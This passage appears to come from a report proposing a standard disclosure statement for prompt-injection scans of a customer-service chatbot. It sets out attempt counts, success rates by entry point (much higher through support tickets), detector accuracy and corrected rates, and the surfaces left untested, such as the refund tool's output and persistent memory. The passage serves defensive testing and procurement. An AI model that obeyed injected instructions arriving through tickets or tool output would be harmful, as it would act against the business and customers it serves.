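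| Scan | Scanner version 3.2, chatbot version 18, default settings, 5 December 2026 |
| Variants tested | Direct and indirect; single messages and conversations of up to ten messages; English text only |
| Entry points tested | Two of four: the chat window and support tickets |
| Attempts | 600 through the chat window and 200 through support tickets |
| Attempts flagged as successful | 54 of 600 (9%) in the chat window; 60 of 200 (30%) in support tickets |
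| Detector accuracy | On 200 replies labelled by hand, caught 84 of 100 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 failed ones |
| Success rate after correction for detector errors | About 4% in the chat window and 31% in support tickets |
| Planted flaws | Found 3 of 5; one false alarm on five safe versions; three runs each |
| Not tested | The returns policy; the output of the refund tool; images and audio; instructions that persist in memory; other languages |

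The statement should include the detector's accuracy because correcting for it cuts the chat window's success rate by more than half, though it barely changes the rate for support tickets. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would also let a buyer apply a minimum standard for detectors, if regulators or customers ever agree on one.

A vendor could fill in the variants, the entry points, the detector's accuracy and most of the last row before a sale, because these depend mainly on the tool. The buyer could then plant flaws in the places the vendor says the tool reaches, and arrange other tests for the rest.
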